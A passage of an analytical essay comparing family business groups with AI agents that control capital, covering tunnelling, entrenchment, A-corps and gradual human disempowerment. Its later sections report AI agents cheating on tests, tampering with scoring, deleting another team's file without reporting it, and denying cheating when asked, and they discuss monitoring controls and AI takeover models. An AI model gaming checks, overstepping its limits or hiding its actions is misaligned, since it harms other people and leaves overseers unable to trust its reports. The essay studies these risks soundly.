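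This is better evidence of harm to the economy than the Indian study provides, because it concerns how well capital was used and not just who received it. But it is unclear whether the harm came about the way the model describes. In the model, groups help in a range of weak protection and do harm in a middle range. Korea fits only if it was already in the middle range before 1997. Almeida and Wolfenzon place it there, but Liu and colleagues describe markets in those years as underdeveloped and protection as weak, which sounds closer to the range where groups should help.

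The chaebol of those years did not favour their stronger companies, either. Korea before 1997 is therefore not a test of the model's most surprising prediction, that an efficient group can harm the economy, because capital was probably being misused both within the groups and outside them. Liu and colleagues also list other reasons banks may have favoured the chaebol, including state influence over lending and the ability of group companies to guarantee one another's debts.

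### Groups that stay when markets improve

Cho, an economist at the Korea Development Institute, published a model in 2019 that suggests waiting for markets to improve may not work, even if groups harm other firms only while markets are half developed.

In the model, people who differ in wealth and talent choose each year whether to work for a wage, run a firm alone or build a pyramid of two companies. As in Almeida and Wolfenzon's model of pyramids, the risk that owners will divert cash makes it hard for a poor but talented person to raise money. A rich person can build a pyramid, hire the talented person to run the lower company and finance it from the upper one. When owners can divert between 30% and 70% of cash flow, these groups help the economy accumulate more capital.

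As investor protection improves, talented people find it easier to start their own firms, so hiring them costs more. Rich people with little talent still build pyramids in the hope of finding a good manager cheaply, but many no longer find one, so the economy ends up with more parent companies and fewer productive subsidiaries. Groups can still raise more outside capital than a stand-alone firm whose owner is equally wealthy, and their demand raises the price of capital for everyone.

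Cho compares an economy where owners can divert 50% with one where they can divert 10%. Stand-alone entrepreneurs hold 40% of all wealth in the first and 18% in the second, although their number is about the same. Once owners can divert only 20% or less, better investor protection no longer raises output. The number of group companies barely falls.

The figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any country. Cho chose some of the assumptions by rule of thumb and made people in the model unusually impatient so the computer would find a solution faster. The impatience matters because part of the loss comes from rich families saving less when they can use other people's money. The model also cannot explain why groups are common in some rich countries and rare in others.

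In one calculation, when owners can divert 30%, a group may raise twice as much capital as a stand-alone firm from the same amount of the owner's money. If the law made the group's controller keep 13% of the shares in each company instead of 10%, almost all of that advantage would disappear. Cho warns that the example is deliberately stark and that the minimum would probably have to be much higher in practice.

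Recent Korean evidence also suggests that better markets have not solved the problem. According to *Business Groups and Declining Allocative Efficiency in Korea*, the country's labour and capital have been allocated less efficiently since 2011, mostly among members of the large groups whose cross-shareholdings the government restricts. Because these groups use so much of both, this loss of efficiency accounts for much of the recent slowdown in productivity.

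Evidence from Korea also suggests that business groups misallocate labour and capital. If another unit of labour and capital would bring in far more revenue at one company than at another, moving it there would usually raise output. These gaps in what an extra unit would bring in widened as groups came to make up more of the Korean economy, both among companies in the same group and between groups and other firms. They narrowed when a founder died and the group broke up. A founder's death is a useful test because it rarely depends on how well the companies are doing. Families may arrange their shareholdings to reduce inheritance tax, which would leave some companies better able to borrow than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects. By one estimate, groups account for about a third of the misallocation in the Korean economy.

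This is compatible with the findings of Liu and colleagues, who studied firms outside the groups using data that end in 2010. Korean groups may have stopped harming other firms' access to finance but become worse at using their own capital.

### Do groups keep courts and markets weak?

All of these models take investor protection as given. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung argued in a 2005 review article that groups may help to determine it. Where a few families control much of the economy through pyramids, their political influence is in proportion to what they control, which is far more than they own. Strong courts and open capital markets would limit what they can divert from their firms and help their rivals raise money. The families therefore have reason to use their influence to keep these institutions weak, and weak institutions keep the groups valuable. Morck, Wolfenzon and Yeung call this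 *economic entrenchment*.

The wedge between a family's control and its ownership can give it a reason to oppose a reform that would raise its companies' profits. Suppose the companies earn 200 a year. The family diverts 40 and has a claim on 25% of the remaining 160, so it gets 80 in all. A reform would stop the diversion and make finance cheaper, raising profits to 260. The family's quarter would then be 65, so it would lose 15, while the other shareholders would gain 75. If the family owned every share, it would gain 60 and support the reform.

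The family can also use the companies' money to fight the reform. Spending 20 on a campaign to avoid a loss of 15 would not make sense if the family paid the whole bill, but its share is only 5.

But a family may oppose reform even without a wedge. Suppose the reform also lets rivals raise money, and their competition cuts the group's post-reform profits from 260 to 180. A family that owned the whole group would then earn 20 less than the 200 it earns now. A law that narrowed the wedge would remove one reason to resist reform, but the threat of competition would remain.

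This argument changes how to count a group's benefits. In the pyramid example, the family created 30 of value, but with better courts a more capable entrepreneur would have created 56. The group deserves credit for the 30 if the courts are weak for unrelated reasons, but if they are weak because the family lobbied against reform, the group has cost the economy 26. Comparing the group with stand-alone firms in the same country cannot reveal this loss, because those firms operate under the same courts.

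Many business groups have political power. Khanna and Yafeh report that in the 1910s the two largest Japanese zaibatsu, Mitsui and Mitsubishi, each virtually controlled one of the main parties in parliament. More recently, the Federation of Korean Industries, which the chaebol dominate, tried to block some corporate governance reforms, and the Bombay Club, a circle of Indian industrialists, lobbied to keep multinational companies out. Countries where a few families dominate business tend to grow more slowly, but whether the families cause the slow growth is disputed.

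### When groups build institutions

Khanna and Yafeh reply that researchers too readily assume that groups and governments work together at the public's expense. Groups have sometimes improved the institutions around them. The zaibatsu invested in infrastructure that markets needed and started new industries. Korean groups lobbied for economic liberalisation in the 1980s. In British India, the Birla group financed Indian entrepreneurs when British firms dominated business.

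Governments have often been hostile to groups, too. The Chinese Communist Party harmed them when it took power in 1949, and General Pinochet's government in Chile adopted policies against concentrated ownership after 1973. Khanna and Yafeh suggest treating the relationship between governments and groups as a game in which each side responds to the other. The game may end in an exchange of favours or in an uneasy coexistence in which neither side gets what it wants.

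Favours are not necessarily wasteful. After the race riots of 1969, the Malaysian government transferred assets from the Chinese minority, which dominated business, to poorer Malays, and new groups formed around Malay entrepreneurs. The transfers were costly to the Chinese, but Khanna and Yafeh argue for comparing them with what might have happened if ethnic tension had kept growing. They knew of no study that had tried to do this.

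These examples show that entrenchment is not inevitable, but it may still be common. Korean groups supported liberalisation in the 1980s and later opposed governance reforms, which suggests that the same group can support some reforms and resist others. Liberalisation offered the chaebol more freedom and new sources of money, while better governance would have limited how the families could use that money. If this is typical, groups will help to build institutions they can use and resist those that restrain them. A group may build a port or railway that also serves its competitors if its own gain is large enough, but it has much less reason to want courts in which minority shareholders can sue the family.

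Testing this would require long historical records of what groups lobbied for and what happened afterwards. Khanna and Yafeh knew of no systematic study of this kind, and most research compares companies over only a few years. The Korean crisis is again the nearest thing to an experiment. Aghion, Guriev and Jo say it substantially reduced the chaebol's political influence. If that influence had been holding other firms back, those firms should have done better afterwards, and Liu and colleagues' results fit this. But Korea reformed its financial markets and shareholder protection at the same time, so the improvement may have come from better access to finance, weaker chaebol influence or both.

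The entrenchment argument fits India less well. Siegel and Choudhury found that Indian groups grew larger and more diversified between 1989 and 2008, while market institutions were developing, and continued to spend much more heavily than stand-alone firms on marketing and technology. Groups that can prosper under better institutions have less reason to block them in general, but they may still fight particular rules. A family that diverts money will lose from stronger shareholder protection even if its companies compete well.

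## Could AI control over capital be efficient for the same reason?

Defenders of business groups argue that a family may use money better than the available markets would, even if it owns little of what it controls. The same could be true of AI systems that manage other people's money. *AI control over capital* means the extent to which AI systems in practice decide how to use money and productive assets, whoever owns them. The most relevant systems are AI agents, programs that can plan a task and carry it out, for example by placing orders and making payments.

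### The widest possible wedge

Legally, an AI agent has no wedge, because it has neither votes nor a claim on profits. But if a company lets an agent make all its investment decisions, the agent has 100% of the control in practice and 0% of the cash-flow rights. That is a wedge of 100 percentage points, the widest possible, compared with 37.5 points for the family at the top of the three-link pyramid.

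A wedge of 100 points would be alarming in a family, because the family would bear none of a company's losses. But the family that sold overpriced land to company C gained because it owned the land, whereas an AI agent usually owns no land and has no relatives who need salaries.

Tunnelling also depends on the controller having a larger stake in one company than in another, so an agent with no stake in either gains nothing from it and has no financial motive to keep money in a company with poorer prospects. The wedge is therefore even weaker evidence about an AI than about a family.

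However, an agent that owns nothing also has no financial reason to be careful. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, a chief executive who gets 5% of output loses only 1 unit by wasting 20 units of output. An agent would lose nothing, so its care has to come from its training. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare training an agent to writing a contract that can never cover every case, so nobody can be sure what goal the agent is pursuing.

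The people behind the agent may also have stakes. A family could instruct an agent to tunnel on its behalf. Hadfield and Koh also warn that agents might favour certain marketplaces, or that a third party might manipulate their choices. In such cases, measuring the wedge of whoever steers the agent is more useful.

### What void would AI fill?

AI would mainly make up for a shortage of human attention. Finding suppliers, comparing their offers, reading contracts and checking deliveries all take someone's time, and many decisions are too small to justify it. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that AI agents can make these tasks cheaper but also create new monitoring and verification costs.

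Suppose a company makes many small purchases and could save 5 on each by shopping around. An employee's time would cost 8 per purchase, so nobody does it. An AI agent can do it for 0.50, but 2% of the time it makes a mistake that costs 100, or 2 per purchase on average. The company still gains 2.50 per purchase. If an employee checks every purchase at a cost of 5 each, the mistakes disappear but the company loses 0.50 per purchase. Delegation pays only if checking is cheap or the company can safely leave most decisions unchecked.

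This shortage of attention exists in rich countries as well as poor ones, and a government cannot end it by reforming the courts. So the prediction that business groups should fade as markets develop does not carry over directly to AI.

The argument may also apply to a second void, the lack of institutions for AI agents themselves. A company has to register with a state before it can sue or be sued, and a credit-rating agency needs to know whom it is rating. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents have no equivalent identity and registration system. A company that cannot tell whether a stranger's agent will keep its promises may prefer to have its own agents deal with each other, just as group companies trade among themselves where courts are slow. If the analogy is right, this advantage should shrink once agents have reliable identities and records.

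### Moving money and copying workers

A single AI system that moved funds among many companies would resemble an internal capital market. In Stein's account, a human headquarters has trouble ranking very different projects. An AI system might avoid this limit because it could study far more projects than a family can, and Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents can exchange information almost instantly. But loans between companies with different shareholders would still need a fair interest rate.

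Copied agents may be less useful in a crisis, which is when internal capital markets helped most. Ten managers who each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging the demand for cement will almost never all be wrong at once. Ten copies of one agent might all be wrong 5% of the time, and every company they run could then be short of cash at the same time. Hadfield and Koh give the example of the 2010 "Flash Crash", which wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made the crash worse.

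Copies of a trained model that switch between tasks resemble an internal labour market, but a group can put a new copy to work at its cement maker while the original keeps working at its hotels. If the group moved eight employees instead, the hotels would be eight people short. With copies, nobody has to agree to move or receive severance pay, and the main limit is the cost of computing power.

On the other hand, a group has an advantage in hiring its own engineers because its managers already know them, whereas any company can rent the same AI model. A group would regain some advantage by training the model further on its own data. Hadfield and Koh argue that a firm can copy what one agent learns to all its other agents. Such copying would favour large groups for much the same reason that a shared training centre does.

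### Larger firms or smaller ones?

Economists have long asked why one giant firm does not produce everything. Part of the answer is that people are slow to communicate and need supervision. Hadfield and Koh suggest that AI agents need not have either limit, and developers can try to design them not to shirk. They describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. In the model, as AI makes it cheaper to keep different capabilities in one firm, the economy suddenly shifts from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries.

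Such firms might be conglomerates or business groups, depending on whether each business kept its own shareholders. Hadfield and Koh wrote in an earlier draft of the chapter that it is unclear whether people would be worse off, because large firms do not always have market power and market power does not always harm consumers.

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predict the opposite for some industries. They expect agents to make buying from outside so cheap that firms will do less themselves. Linking 100 suppliers directly to one another means maintaining 4,950 links. A shared technical standard reduces that to 100, one per supplier.

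The firm still has to check the suppliers' work, and Klein and Wieczorek's prediction depends on how quickly the cost of checking rises with the number of suppliers. They assume that checking a job with *k* suppliers costs an amount roughly proportional to *k*^*γ*, and their prediction requires *γ* to be below 1. If *γ* is 0.5, a job with 16 suppliers costs four times as much to check as a job with one. If faults in one supplier's work tend to cause faults in another's, the cost may rise much faster, and keeping the work inside the firm would again be cheaper.

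Klein and Wieczorek expect small firms to gain mainly where knowledge changes quickly, common standards are possible and customers can easily switch systems. Heavily regulated or capital-intensive industries may resist the change. The two founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business, so they have an interest in the prediction, but they acknowledge that AI could also make large firms easier to run.

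Coase's argument shows why both outcomes are possible. In the earlier example, a factory made a part for 120 because buying it would have cost 140, including 40 in transaction costs. If agents reduce the 40 to 10, the factory should buy the part for 110. But if they also reduce the cost of making it to 105, the factory should still make it. The choice depends on which option is cheaper after both reductions. Both papers are theoretical and don't measure how much either cost falls.

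Even if firms shrink, AI control over capital could grow. A thousand small firms might all use copies of one developer's model to decide what to buy and whom to fund. Klein and Wieczorek themselves say that a few suppliers of AI models may come to dominate. Hadfield and Koh suggest that a developer could sell competing firms agents that are good at colluding to keep prices high. The developer would then influence many firms without owning shares in any of them, so its influence would not show up in a count of business groups.

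### How much do agents decide now?

The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority surveyed financial firms in 2024. According to Gong, 75% of the firms already used AI, and 55% of reported uses involved some automated decision-making. Only a small share of uses were fully autonomous. These figures are old for a fast-moving technology, and they count uses rather than the money involved, so a program that approves small refunds counts as much as one that trades bonds.

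The technology for agents to spend money has since developed. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for example, has a system that lets agents pay for data and online services with stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. Gong expects agents to experiment most freely in decentralised finance, where software can already hold and move assets without a bank account. Traditional finance has more obstacles, such as identity checks and liability rules.

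Gong mainly recommends "bounded autonomy", in which an agent acts within a mandate and leaves records that others can check. This is harder than it sounds, because the agent may depend on a model from one company, data from another and a digital wallet from a third. A bank would have to know whether each step stayed within the mandate, not just whether it had authorised the agent.

### Does AI allocate resources well?

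Some of the best evidence comes from AI research, where computing time is expensive and researchers must choose which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on eight research tasks. The model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt on each.

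The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it could reach the same result in less than half the computing time. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of its lead is uncertain. An average run by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as one by an expert. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

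This is strong evidence that AI can allocate a scarce resource well when it soon learns how each choice turned out. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks for their quick feedback. A family that builds a cement plant may wait years to learn whether it was a good idea, and it cannot quickly try again. The models also worked on problems chosen for them, whereas an investor has to decide which problems are worth funding.

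*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that decision by asking models which was better in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers and 50% for a coin toss. But the test measures agreement with people, not whether the preferred research succeeded, so a model would lose marks for being right where the researchers were wrong. TasteVal, which scores actual results, also tested newer models.

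Neither test shows whether an AI would pick the right companies. Researchers could find out by repeating the study of Chinese groups with AI in charge and checking whether money goes to the companies with the best opportunities.

### How often do agents cheat?

An allocator also has to be honest. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which runs each model through 25 scenarios several times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

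OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Opus 5.5, the best performer in TasteVal, cheated in 4.1%, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). If these rates carried over to real work, a company whose agent made 10,000 decisions a month could expect about 80 cases of cheating from GPT-6.2 Astra and 410 from Opus 5.5.

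Most of this is not diversion in the sense used for families, because the agent takes no money for itself. An agent that fakes a good score is more like a manager who falsifies the accounts. But some cases do resemble tunnelling, because the agent completes its own task by harming someone else. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

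Agents may also conceal what they have done. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Those results date from July 2026, and Gray Swan's results suggest that at least some newer models rarely cheat.

TasteVal offers more encouraging evidence. An AI agent auditing the final results of four leading models, including Opus 5.5, found no cheating. The auditor was based on Opus 5.5, and although people reviewed every case it flagged, it could have missed others. Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the final test scores from the models and used two other AI systems to monitor what passed between each model and the system that ran its experiments. The result shows that a capable allocator can work honestly under tight controls,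 but not how it would behave without them.

Controls of this kind seem feasible. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a log of cases in which agents misbehaved, includes 25 that combined overreach with deception. The agent did not effectively disable the monitoring or erase the evidence in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But monitoring by people uses the human attention that the agents are supposed to save. AI monitors can take over much of the work, though a monitor built from the same model as the agent may share its blind spots.

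### What a family has at stake

Even a typical chaebol family, with its small claim on profits, has more reason to look after a company than an agent with no claim. A family may also have spent decades building a reputation it wants to pass on, whereas an AI model may be obsolete within months.

The developer of an AI model has a reputation to protect, as do the owners of a business group whose companies all share a name. But copies of one model can share a fault, so they may all fail in the same way at once.

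Reputation also requires reliable records. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify theirs. It is also unclear whether records should last forever, because customers might then stick with a few agents that have long histories and never try better new ones.

An agent may also want something that no family would want, since even a family that overbuilds wants to live off the profits eventually. In their earlier draft, Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some machines tend to multiply too quickly, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the rest. These machines take over, until AI produces only more AI and people have nothing left to consume. The result is extreme and theoretical, but it shows that fast growth and constant reinvestment do not prove that an allocator serves the people whose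 money it uses.

An AI agent should be easier to restrain than a family in one respect. Outside shareholders cannot take away a family's votes, but an agent has only delegated authority, which its owner may be able to withdraw, at least formally.

### A company run by AI

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a legal form called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, for agents that manage money. People would own it and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, currently requires directors to be human.

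An A-corp would act through a secure digital key. The AI manager that held the key could give other agents limited permissions, such as spending up to $100, and could revoke them. Each action would leave a signed record that investigators could trace to the A-corp and its human owners. The law would require the owners to identify themselves publicly.

Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to discipline agents as well as their owners. An agent needs money and computing power to pursue any goal. An A-corp that harms somebody may have to pay damages, so its managers have a reason to avoid harm and keep untrustworthy agents away from its money. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, so an agent has something to lose even without a share of the profits. This works only if agents plan ahead and respond to such threats.

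A weakness is that the owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. Suppose an A-corp with assets of 100 can earn 20 from a project that has a 10% chance of causing 1,000 of damage. The expected damage is 100, which is more than the 20 earned, so the project should not go ahead. But the A-corp can lose only its assets of 100, so its expected loss is 10 and it gains 10 on average. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when a company has too little capital, and that lawmakers could impose unlimited liability if necessary.

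One person could also own many A-corps, which would then form a business group in the ordinary sense. The owner could put the riskiest work in one A-corp and let it go bankrupt alone. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp would discourage its managers from creating too many. The examples of Korea and Chile suggest that making the A-corps disclose what they lend and sell to one another would be another safeguard.

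An owner unhappy with an A-corp could take out all its money as dividends and close it. But Arbel and colleagues suggest that the owner of a successful one might pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of its assets for their own goals. If the AIs could use 5 of every 100 in profit, they would in effect have a 5% claim, and the wedge would narrow from 100 points to 95. Their claim would be no larger than that of the chief executive who preferred to waste 20 of output. To match the stake of a typical chaebol family, the owner would have to give the AIs about 13% of the profits, and the AIs would then be building up capital for their own purposes.

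## Would efficient AI control show that people still have influence?

AI agents could control capital efficiently even if people had lost *human influence*, their practical ability to set, contest and reverse what the economy does. If researchers repeated the best studies of business groups with AI agents in charge, they might find that the agents use money better than people do, but this would not show that people still had influence. Similarly, company B in the pyramid example created value, but A's minority shareholders had no say in whether to build it.

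### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on their labour and spending. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of national output, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Workers can pressure a company by striking, and customers by boycotting it, but only while the company depends on them.

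The argument starts with AI becoming better than people at choosing investments, suppliers and staff. A company that insists on close human oversight falls behind its competitors, so owners hand over more decisions. Firms and workers stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes people a worse alternative to AI. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy. Restrepo (2025) also finds this in a model where computers can do all economically valuable work, with labour's share of national income falling towards zero. Once people have less to spend, companies have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to listen to its citizens, much like a government funded by oil.

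This can happen even if no AI seeks power and each does exactly what its task requires. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer but direct a shrinking share of the economy. Rapid growth could hide this for a long time. In the extreme version, people can no longer afford land, energy or other necessities.

Suppose two owners each start with 100 and reinvest everything they earn. One relies on human managers and earns 5% a year, while the other relies on AI and earns 8%. After 20 years they have 265 and 466, so the share of the combined total that human managers direct has fallen from half to 36%, even though nobody has taken anything from the first owner. After 50 years that share is about 20%.

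In this argument, people lose influence because AI is efficient. If AI allocated capital badly, owners would take the decisions back. Evidence that AI allocates capital well therefore cannot refute the argument, and it supports the first step. It doesn't support the later steps, for which Kulveit and colleagues rely on incentives and historical comparisons. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. That assumption has held so far, but it may not hold for the decades that some versions of the argument need.

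### Would owning the capital be enough?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would lose their wages but keep their property. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do earn wages, competition among copies may push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they use, and governments could tax anything above that. Owners would not need to understand the new economy, because a capable AI could invest for them, as a fund manager does today. On this view, handing decisions to AI could even increase people's control, if the AI is better than people at getting what people want.

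Even according to the reply, most people own little capital, so economic power would end up with a small number of owners. Its argument is only that not everyone would lose influence, and that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with help from AI.

Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's counter-argument that owning capital does not preserve power when technology changes fast. The English landed aristocracy was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs because its wealth was in land, while the highest returns were in factories and railways. An owner can try to avoid this by buying a share of everything, but new companies are often closed to outside investors during their fastest growth.

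Even small yearly losses of ownership add up. If the economy grows by 5% a year and 1% of the original owners' share passes to newcomers each year, then after a century the owners are about 48 times richer, but their share of the economy has fallen to 37% of what it was. If the newcomers are AI systems that can hold property, this loss of share is relative disempowerment.

The history is weaker evidence against the reply than it looks. English landowners had nobody to find the best new factories for them and faithfully pass on the profits. An AI that did this would remove much of their disadvantage. So the example leaves open whether the AI would be faithful and whether its owners could tell.

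A more direct problem with relying on ownership is that it may not bring control. Outside investors in a typical chaebol company, for example, have a claim on most of its profits but decide very little. People could end up in the same position in an economy run by AI, with a legal right to the profits and no practical control over how companies earn them.

Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded. That is a fair objection to using the monarchy as an example of gradual change, but someone can still keep a title after losing the power that went with it.

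Ownership also depends on the state. As *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens* points out, a property right is often an entry in a database run by a government or a company, and it is worth only as much as the state is willing to enforce. This is already true today, but a worker who loses all their savings can still earn a wage, unlike somebody who lives entirely off capital.

Much of the dispute is about what kind of AI the argument requires. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the convincing versions either involve misaligned AI, whose aims differ from those of the people it works for, or end with a few people holding power. Kulveit disagrees about misalignment, arguing that a government's AI might faithfully serve the government as an institution while the officials nominally in charge approve whatever it proposes. One of Kulveit's co-authors adds that owners might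 knowingly accept a bargain that keeps them rich for a century and then leaves their AI in charge.

The reply answers the claim that owners must become poor well, but it is much weaker against the claim that most people would lose influence, because most people own too little for ownership to protect them. Ownership protects even large owners only if they can find out what their AI is doing and replace it at a cost they can bear.

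### When would owners take control back?

In an example with invented numbers, an AI manages capital of 100 and earns 8 a year. Human managers would earn 5 if they replaced it. Taking back control would have a one-time cost of 20, for example to hire staff and rebuild records. At a discount rate of 5%, paying 20 once is equivalent to paying 1 a year forever, so recalling the AI would leave the owners with 5 − 1 = 4 a year.

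If the AI diverts *d* a year to purposes the owners never chose, they receive 8 − *d*. They are better off recalling it only if *d* is more than 4. In general, owners recall the AI if

*d* > (*A* − *F*) + *rK*

where *A* is what the AI earns, *F* is what the fallback would earn, *r* is the discount rate and *K* is the cost of recall.

| Situation | AI earns | People would earn | Owners recall the AI if it diverts more than | Owners' income at that point |
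|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Human skill decays | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| AI improves | 12 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 12 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

A better AI and a weaker fallback both leave more room for drift. The last column shows that the income that owners can count on depends only on the fallback and the cost of recall. When the AI improves from 8 to 12, the owners may receive the extra 4, but the threat of recall doesn't guarantee them any of it.

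The threshold limits how much the AI can divert but doesn't predict how much it will. An honest AI that earns 12 passes on all 12. Owners could also switch to a rival AI. If the rival would earn 7.5, divert nothing and cost 10 to install, they would switch as soon as the first AI diverted more than 1. If the rival would itself divert 3, the threshold would return to 4. Competition between AI systems can protect the owners' income, but an AI controls the capital whether or not the owners switch.

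Market prices may also limit diversion. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models an agent that divides computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agent cares about both the company's profit and its test score. It diverts capacity *b* up to the point where

*mπ* = *ψ*/(*b*₀ + *b*)

On the left, *π* is the profit from one more unit of useful work, and *m* is the fraction of profit that people can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that hits every company. The right side is the gain in score from one more unit of diversion, which shrinks as the agent diverts more. The constants *ψ* and *b*₀ set the size of this gain and how fast it shrinks.

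Suppose *ψ* is 12, *b*₀ is 1 and useful work is worth 4 per unit. With no risk of disaster, the agent diverts 2 units. If many agents divert capacity, companies have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. The remaining AI work becomes more profitable. If it is worth 6 per unit, the agent diverts only 1 unit. But diversion also makes a disaster more likely, and a disaster destroys profits without affecting the agent's score. If useful work is still worth 4 per unit but people can expect to keep only 75% of profits, the agent diverts 3 units.

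Because these two effects oppose each other, the same economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Pinter also considers one AI controller that directs many companies, much as a family directs a business group. This controller takes into account that its diversion lowers its companies' wage bill and exposes them to more disasters, so putting more companies under it can raise or lower diversion. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, their central answers implied fairly little diversion, but these answers are guesses, not measurements of how agents behave.

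### Why the fallback may get worse

The fallback may decline because people lose skills they do not use. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person who improves through practice, forgets without it, and delegates more whenever AI does better. Small differences at the start can determine whether the person ends up highly skilled and independent or unskilled and fully reliant on AI.

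Skill in the model runs from 0 to 1. With the model's default rate of forgetting and an AI whose skill is 0.5, a person of equal skill stays on the path to independence only if they start by delegating less than a third of their tasks. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the limit for the same person is at most 11%. Better AI also makes delegation seem to work for longer. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit the model to data, but they cite studies of writing, programming and mathematics in which people did better with AI and then worse once they had to work without it.

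Limiting delegation could preserve people's skills. In the model, if a person always delegates exactly half of their tasks, their skill settles at about a third instead of disappearing. A company that reserves a fixed share of decisions for people would give up some profit each year to keep its fallback. Waiting until something goes wrong may be too late. In another model, from *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people relearn by building on the skill they still have, so removing the AI cannot restore a skill that has almost vanished.

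People may also lose the ability to notice that they need the fallback. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can delegate a task but cannot accurately judge the result. It adds that AI is likely to take over the simple tasks through which junior staff learn. The recall rule assumes that owners know what people would earn in the AI's place, but nobody will know this if no people have managed money for twenty years.

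### Reading a high measure of AI control

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. These figures would be useful, but a high one could reflect either efficient delegation or lost influence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the two by asking whether people can still revise objectives, challenge decisions and take back control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly argues that deferring to an AI is not in itself disempowering.

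Research on business groups suggests six more specific questions. An AI system could do well on the efficiency questions, about voids and returns, and still do badly on the ones about outsiders, recall and rules.

### Is AI control greatest where the void is deepest?

If AI makes up for a shortage of human attention, it should make most of the decisions that are too small or too numerous for people to handle, and a smaller share of the large ones. To check this, researchers need to know how much staff time each kind of decision took before the company adopted AI, and what share of each kind AI makes now.

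Measuring the void after companies adopt AI would be misleading, because a company that has dismissed its purchasing staff will look as if it badly needs an AI to do its buying. AI may also spread fastest where it lets employers avoid obligations that come with hiring people, such as paying social contributions and minimum wages.

### Does control recede when the void closes?

Spain's 2012 labour reform made dismissals cheaper, and membership in business groups became less common afterwards. In a comparable test for AI, researchers would identify a void in advance, fill it and see whether people take decisions back from AI. For example, a company could give some of its purchasing teams, chosen at random, enough staff to compare offers themselves.

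AI control may persist because the AI has improved and the teams still have a good reason to use it. An apparent fall in AI control may only mean that people have started signing off on the AI's decisions. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) suggests looking for approval chains in which people ratify a decision without reconstructing the reasons for it. Researchers could ask the people who signed to explain a sample of decisions without the AI's help.

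### Do funds reach better uses?

Repeating the study of Chinese groups on groups run by an AI would show only whether the AI favours the best of the companies it already manages. Researchers would also need records of the projects the AI turned down, including those from outsiders, and of how those projects fared elsewhere.

High returns can be misleading evidence that people still have influence. Suppose AI-run companies spend most of their revenue on chips, electricity and software from other AI-run companies. All of them can be profitable, and a high Tobin's Q will correctly show that investors expect more profit, while households receive very little of what the companies produce. Researchers could detect this by measuring what people consume or by tracing each company's sales to the final buyer. An AI agent may also allocate money to whatever raises its own performance score, so researchers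 should use a measure of success that the agent does not know about.

### Do outsiders lose access?

The study of India's new highways suggests that total investment can be healthy even when some firms are excluded. Researchers could repeat its comparison of loans from different banks to the same firm, using lenders that rely on AI to different degrees.

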